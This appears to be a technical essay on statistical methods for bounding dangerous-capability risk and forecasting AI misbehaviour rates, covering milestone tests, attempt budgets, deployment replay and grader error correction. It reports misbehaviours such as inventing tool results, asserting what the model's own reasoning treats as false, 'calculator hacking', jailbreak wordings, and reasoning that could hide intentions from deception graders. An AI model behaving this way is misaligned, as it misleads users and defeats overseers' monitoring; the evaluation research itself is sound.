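Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026). Phuong and colleagues put a uniform prior on each milestone's success rate and reported a 97.5% credible upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task in one attempt. Both models are long out of date, so the result is now useful only as an example of the method.

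Forty runs can support so small a bound because it applies to the product of four success rates, which are very unlikely to all be near their upper bounds at once. Ten failures at a single milestone give an upper bound of about 28% on its success rate, and multiplying four such bounds gives 1 in 150. The average rate under the posterior is 1/12 per milestone, and (1/12)⁴ is about 1 in 21,000. The reported bound lies between these figures and corresponds to a rate of about 14% at every milestone.

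Multiplying the milestone success rates also lowers the upper confidence bound. If every milestone has the same success rate, 40 failures with no successes bound that rate at 8.8%, the same bound that 40 failed full runs would put on the success rate of a full run. A full attempt has to pass four milestones, so its bound is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal rates that make the 40 failures equally likely have a smaller product, so they don't raise the bound.

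For the same data, the confidence bound is about one-sixth of the Bayesian bound. Under the uniform priors, there is still a chance of about 17% that the true value is above 1 in 16,600.

### Comparing the product with full runs

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents complete often enough to measure the success rate directly. They chose tasks with two to eight milestones in which each stage depends on the one before. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. Each run of a later stage continued from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage, whereas Phuong and colleagues had started later stages from a human-written solution.

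They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order. Nine of the ten success rates measured this way fell within the milestone method's 97.5% intervals. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside the intervals, and the method's average estimate was too low for every task.

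| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (2) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume (2) | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Food sales (2) | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The estimates are too low because the product counts only successes that follow the prescribed path. In the scavenger hunt, 79 of 100 runs reached the right answer, but 33 of those did not submit every intermediate value correctly and in order. Some may have skipped a stage or found another route, and others may have failed to report a value. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do harm should count these successes too.

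Success on these tasks wasn't a rare event, since the lowest success rate was three in 100. Rates measured from 100 runs can easily be off by five percentage points, but the gaps in the middle rows are much larger than that. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse for more complex tasks, which can be completed by more routes than an evaluator can foresee. In debugging a large program, for instance, an agent can often fix the faults in any order.

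If the stages are mandatory and ordered, the method is a clear improvement on full runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of full runs when each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones 5% of the time, and so completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. With 100 runs per milestone, the variance is about 9.6 times lower than with 100 full runs. Some of this reduction comes from making more stage attempts, because most full runs could stop after failing the first milestone. With the same total number of stage attempts, the variance is about five times lower.

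### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues had another method for agents that could not pass the milestones. In expert best-of-N, the model writes N possible next actions at every step, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks the i-th action on the list, that step contributes a factor of

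1/(i(i + 1)),

and the estimate for the whole task is the product of these factors. Picking the first action gives 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The factors for all possible positions add up to 1, so they can serve as a prior over positions. The logarithm of i(i + 1) to base 2 measures the expert's help in bits.

Højmark and colleagues point out that this is a kind of importance sampling, with the expert's choices as the proposal. If nearly every action would make progress, the importance weight should be close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2. Ten trivial steps therefore reduce the estimate by a factor of at least 1,024, even if the agent always gets them right.

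In the repeated-doubling task, for example, the agent has to submit 1, double it, submit the result, and so on. It succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, about what eight first choices would give (1/2⁸). In all ten tasks, the estimates were below the rate at which full runs reached the right answer, and they had little correlation with it. They came from only three runs per task, and the average left out failed runs. Including those runs would have lowered it further.

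No formula can convert bits of help into a success rate. An evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it requires as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would have the same score but very different success rates. The method can still help an evaluator find out what an agent could do with a little guidance, but an expert has to read several options at every step.

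### From one attempt to many

A bound on one attempt does not limit the risk from a user who tries hundreds of times. In an October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a record of failures can cover. They call the series of attempts a campaign and give it a budget of B attempts, each at a single milestone. The number that can be covered depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

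Suppose each of k milestones has success rate p and every failure sends the agent back to the start. To finish, it needs k successes in a row. The winning run can start at any of B − k + 1 points in the campaign and has probability pᵏ at each, so the risk is at most (B − k + 1)pᵏ. For a large budget and small p, this is about

Bpᵏ.

Now suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. It needs k successes in any positions among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose the positions, so the risk is about

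(Bp)ᵏ/k!.

With four milestones, doubling the budget doubles the risk if failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by 16 if failure erases none.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the 40 failures on "Implement paper", with a risk limit of 1% per campaign and 97.5% confidence. If a failure erases all progress, the formula gives (B − 3) × 0.088⁴ ≤ 0.01, which certifies 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, an exact calculation certifies only 10. The approximation (Bp)ᵏ/k! is poor at such a small budget, giving a risk of 2.5% for 10 attempts when the exact figure is 0.8%.

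A computer-assisted proof raises the figure from 169 to 185 attempts. The simple formula slightly overestimates the risk because it assumes a winning run can begin at any attempt, even in the middle of a run that is about to fail. The exact risk is lower, but the computer must check every combination of four success rates that fits the record, because the worst combination has unequal rates. At 186 attempts, four equal rates of 8.8% already give a risk just above 1%. Readers can check the 169 with a calculator, but the code behind the 185 is available only on request.

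| Record of failures and risk limit | Attempts certified if failure erases all progress (by formula) | Attempts certified if it erases none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 20 failures each, 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 milestones, 40 failures each, 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
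| 4 milestones, 10 failures each, 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

The number of milestones can matter far more than the number of runs. By the same formula, 60 failures would certify 222,455 attempts if spread over six milestones, with ten failures each, but only 793 if spread over four. An evaluator could therefore greatly increase the certified budget by dividing a task into more milestones. This is legitimate only if the agent has to pass every added milestone, and each one makes the result depend more on the assumption that the probabilities can be multiplied.

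Real agents probably fall between the two extremes. An agent that fails to install a program usually still has the server it rented earlier. The preprint also covers tasks with save points, where a failure erases only the progress made since the last save point. With one save point halfway through the four milestones, its formula certifies 20 attempts instead of 169. Overestimating how much progress an agent loses can be a serious mistake, because an agent that keeps all its progress and has an 8.8% success rate at each milestone will complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

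The number of failed runs an evaluator must collect also grows much faster when failure erases no progress than when it erases all of it. For four milestones, a budget of a million attempts and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 1,200 failed runs if failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if it erases none. She should generally divide these runs equally among the milestones whose segment (the stretch between two save points) the agent is unlikely to complete within the budget. Runs at a milestone add very little if the agent will almost certainly pass it eventually.

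All these certificates require a fixed number of runs at each milestone, chosen in advance, and a single success at any milestone cancels them.

### The transport assumption

The tests measure success from prepared states, but a deployed agent reaches each milestone with a history. It may remember earlier failures, have notes in its files or get advice from a user. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that, whatever this history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the tests. They call this the transport assumption, and the tests cannot confirm it.

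A limit on the average success rate isn't enough, although it would be easier to justify. In the paper's counterexample, a single hidden factor determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds, which happens with probability r, or every attempt fails. An evaluator who starts a fresh campaign for each test will measure a success rate of r at both milestones of a two-stage task. Multiplying these rates gives r² as the probability of completing the task in two attempts. The true probability is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second in the same campaign.

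Multiplying milestone success rates could plausibly underestimate the risk when success depends on the wording of a user's request. Suppose 5% of wordings defeat a model's safety training and the model then completes all four stages of a dangerous task, while it refuses every stage under the other 95%. Each milestone has a success rate of 5%, so multiplying the four rates gives a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing the whole task, but the true chance is 1 in 20. An evaluator who uses a new wording for each of 40 runs has a 13% chance of seeing every run fail and certifying the model.

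If the evaluator can't rule out shared causes, multiplying across stages doesn't tighten the bound. A full attempt can't succeed more often than any of its stages does on average, so if full attempts succeed with probability r, the chance of 40 failures is at most (1 − r)⁴⁰. This gives the same 8.8% bound on r as 40 full runs. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Bishop and Povyakalo reached the equivalent conclusion for systems that fail only when all their components fail.

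Prepared states can also be easier or harder than the ones an agent reaches by itself. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) cites a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. If dangerous tasks behave the same way, tests from clean states will overstate the agent's chances of success, which is safer than understating them. But this average doesn't establish the transport assumption, because some earlier actions could still make a later stage easier.

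Peng and colleagues suggest comparing the product of the stage rates with the success rate of full runs. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product is 41%. A success rate of only 10% in full runs would mean that earlier work makes later stages harder or that the product omits some other factor. A rate above 41% could mean that the agent recovers from mistakes or adapts. The comparison is uninformative when both rates are near zero, so an evaluator with 40 failures would have to make it on easier tasks and assume that the result also applies to the harder ones.

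A hint's effect may not carry over even to the next version of the same model. When Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint that had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash made runs less likely to find the information.

### Alternative routes and learning

The certificate also assumes that the agent can't reach the goal without passing every milestone. This may not hold, since a third of all runs in the scavenger hunt got the right answer without completing the prescribed sequence. Suppose each attempt also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a dangerous task by an unforeseen route. Over 169 attempts, the risk from this route alone is 16%, well above the 1% limit. Runs that start at a milestone and stop when the agent passes or fails it may never reveal the route. Full runs can, but bounding the route's probability at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 of them in which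 the agent never completes the task that way.

Learning between attempts breaks the transport assumption more gradually. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing a milestone on its first attempt and learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by one percentage point. Tests from a fresh state will measure 1%, which implies an 18% chance of passing within 20 attempts, but the true chance is about 90%. A user who reads the error messages and improves the instructions could have the same effect, even if the agent remembers nothing.

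An evaluator can make the assumption more credible by giving the agent any help during testing that it could have in deployment, such as notes from failed attempts, hints from an expert and several wordings of the request. If the agent still fails every time, an upper bound on its success rate is easier to defend. Part of the testing budget should go to long campaigns in which the agent keeps its memory and files, because tests that start from a fresh state can't measure what it learns from failure.

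## Predicting failure rates by replaying past conversations

Testing milestones works for a dangerous task that an evaluator can define in advance. It can't show how often a new chatbot will lie about its work or write hateful text in everyday use, because that depends on what people ask it. But a developer has a record of what people asked the previous model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, in which a new model responds to conversations that users had with an older one. Statistically, this is direct sampling with trials drawn from real traffic.

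### Replaying a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations and pick user messages from them at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and write a grader prompt for each kind worth tracking.
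5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The data left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for them.

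Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional test suites, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Forecasts compared with later traffic

The strictest check covered 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These final forecasts came after the release but a day before the researchers first looked at the GPT-5.4 results.

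The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
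| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

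Across all the models, OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give about the same median. But assuming that GPT-5.2's rates will continue also gives a similar median, so the median is weak evidence about the simulation's value. The results didn't support the main registered hypothesis, which was that the simulation would beat this assumption. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average under the registered scoring rule.

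Another concern is that nine of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of 1.5, while none were too high by that much.

The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It also predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

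This comparison covers three releases, and only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The challenging prompts were wrong in six cases. Three of those concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the researchers counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9.

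### How rare a failure replay can detect

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This matches the roughly 200,000 conversations available from each earlier model. A failure at that rate appears once on average in a sample of that size, which is too few to measure the rate well. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires a rate of about 1 in 67,000, and estimating the rate with a relative error of 30% requires about 1 in 18,000.

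Finding an unknown kind of failure is harder, because someone has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A failure with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average and fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds, which supports an upper bound of 1 in 35,000 on the rate of any new kind. This bound is about seven times weaker than the rule of three would give for a failure the evaluator already knows to look for.

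The audit's sensitivity is largely untested. The researchers report that replaying conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. To estimate rates this low, a developer can extrapolate from the riskiest conversations or, as Williams and colleagues suggest, replay risky conversations more often and reweight the results.

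### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have a developer's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. In a sample of this size, one failure corresponds to a rate of 1 in 100,000, and a failure must have a rate of about 1 in 33,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

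Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, the average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often. In Sheahan and Carroll's comparison of five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real traffic.

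The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through many steps. WildChat contains little of either. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An auditor would also have to grade most models without seeing their private reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' tests, this raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1.

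### False flags at low failure rates

The same graders measured the forecast and the outcome, so all these comparisons are between the rates at which graders flagged replies. If a grader wrongly flags the same kind of harmless reply before and after release, the two rates will agree even if neither is close to the real failure rate.

Suppose the true failure probability is p = 10⁻⁵. The grader flags 90% of failures (its sensitivity, s) and 1 in 1,000 clean replies (its false-positive rate, f). A million replies then give these average counts:

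| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 |
| Clean replies | 1,000 | 998,990 |

The reported rate is about 10⁻³, which is 100 times too high, and 99% of the flags are false. If the true failure rate doubled, the number of flags would rise only from 1,009 to 1,018. Random variation in the count is about 32, so the evaluator would almost certainly miss the change.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use a language model to label a daily sample of what Pinterest users see. They calculate that if 0.1% of the content breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags false. They therefore write the model's prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

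OpenAI's graders must have false-positive rates below 1 in 1,000 on the rarest behaviours. The extremism grader flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 1 in 20,000. But nearly all of those flags could still be false, and we can't tell from the flag rate alone how many are.

### Correcting the flag rate

The rate of flags, q, is made up of correct flags and false ones:

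q = sp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (0.001009 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives 10⁻⁵, the right answer. But the evaluator has to know f very precisely. If she believes it is 0.00099, only 1% too low, the corrected estimate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the true value. If she believes it is 0.00102, the estimate is negative.

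She has to estimate f and s from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It starts from the approximate variance

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of replies the grader has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and failed replies that people have labelled. Scoring more replies shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 labelled clean replies, the second term alone gives a standard error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 35 times p. Reducing it to 10% of p would take about 1.2 billion labelled clean replies. If people labelled random replies and counted the failures without using the grader at all, they would need about ten million.

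*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for when a grader saves human labels. For rare failures, the condition is roughly f < s²p, so the grader in the example would need a false-positive rate below about 8 in a million. Graders rarely saved labels even in the paper's experiments, where wrong answers were frequent. On a text-based exam, only 6 of 56 pairings of a grader with a tested model required fewer human labels than direct human checking, and on an exam with images none did.

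Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't estimate s and f separately. People label a random sample of replies, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from the overall flag rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

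This advantage doesn't help much when failures are rare. By the variance formula, the basic method would have about 100 times the variance of simply counting failures in the labelled sample. A refined version gives the grader an adjustable weight, but even with the best weight, its variance would be less than 1% lower than that of the simple count.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model and human labels to build confidence sequences. In one test on headlines, its method needed 17% fewer human labels than the best competing method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the reduction may not hold for rare failures.

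Reusing one model's grader calibration for the next model is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch between the two models biases the comparison by an amount proportional to 1/(s − f). In one of his tests, this made the better model appear worse. Fiedler recommends checking s − f for each model before trusting a corrected result, but that check isn't enough for rare failures. If f rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011 with a new model, s − f hardly changes, but the old calibration would make the new model's failure rate look 12 times too high.

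### Reviewing every flag

A second review is usually a better remedy. In the example, experts could read all 1,009 flagged replies and confirm the nine real failures. This is about a thousandth of the work of reading all million, and it removes the false flags without an estimate of f.

The reviewers also need to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, ten will remain with the nine real failures, and the estimate will still be about twice what it should be. A second AI grader with the same error rates as the first would leave only one false flag if the two graders' mistakes were independent. But two graders often misjudge the same replies, and if the second repeats half of the first's false flags, 500 will remain.

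Reviewing flags can't recover the failures that the grader missed, because it didn't flag them. The nine confirmed failures are consistent with one missed failure or with hundreds. They give an estimate of sp, the grader's sensitivity times the failure rate, so calculating p requires a separate estimate of s.

Estimating the grader's sensitivity from random replies takes a large number of labels, because few of the replies will be failures. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the variance of the estimate as s(1 − s)/(Np) for N labelled replies. In the example, measuring a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of ten percentage points would take about 900,000 labels. An evaluator could instead test the grader on failures she wrote herself, but those may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

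*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes a validation design for medical records that also suits this problem. Experts review every flagged case and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If the sample contains c missed cases among m records, the estimated total number of missed cases is c/m times the number of unflagged records.

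With rare failures, c will usually be zero. Tang and colleagues' variance formula then gives zero, so the evaluator needs an exact bound. If 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate among unflagged replies, or about 1,000 failures in the example. Lowering that bound to 10 failures takes about 300,000 reviews. A good grader can therefore greatly reduce the human review needed to estimate p, but the upper bound still depends on how many unflagged replies people have read.

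Reviewers can sample more heavily from conversations where missed failures seem likely. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues used importance sampling to favour content with high risk scores, which raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. The same approach would find missed failures faster if they tend to have high scores, but it would help little with kinds of failure that the scoring model doesn't detect. This is a particular worry for deception, because OpenAI's graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect it. If that reasoning stopped revealing the model's intentions, graders would flag less deception both in the simulation and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate.

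### Users who respond to the new model

Replaying past conversations measures the new model's failure rate on the old model's traffic. To separate the error this causes from other errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The change in traffic made estimates wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, including a different system for generating replies, which they say they have since fixed.

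The figure of 2.5 may understate the effect of users adapting to a model, because the GPT-5.4 traffic came only from the second and third weeks after release. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for a kind of forbidden help, and the old model gives it 1% of the time, so the failure rate p is 10⁻⁵. If a new model gives it 2% of the time, replaying the old conversations will forecast a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. But if users discover this and send three times as many such requests, the real rate becomes 6 × 10⁻⁵. Replaying more of the old conversations would make the forecast more precise, but it would still miss the increase in requests.

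Each replay also stops after one reply. The earlier turns come from the old model, so the simulation can't show how a user would react to the new model's answers or whether a long conversation with it would go wrong. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their forecasts could still miss failures that develop slowly.

Replaying the latest conversations should improve the predictions, because failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. A developer who expects a particular change, such as more programming questions, can reweight the replies to match. Old conversations don't include requests that only a new feature makes possible, so the developer has to write tests for them or release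 the feature to a few users first.

### Replaying agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 write the response each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees.

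To check how realistic the simulated runs were, they showed another grader based on GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

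A result near 50% shows that typical runs look realistic to that grader. The grader may overlook the same flaws as the simulator because both use the same model. The result is much weaker evidence about rare failures. If an agent does damage only after an error message that appears in one run in 10,000, a simulator that never produces this message could still score almost exactly 50%, but the predicted rate of damage would be zero.

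The simulated runs also reproduced the real rates of misbehaviour fairly closely when GPT-5.4 replayed its own work. This is the easiest case, because the agent often repeats its original steps and the simulator can copy the recorded responses. When a new model takes different steps, the simulator has fewer recorded responses to copy, and new kinds of failure are most likely to occur during those steps.
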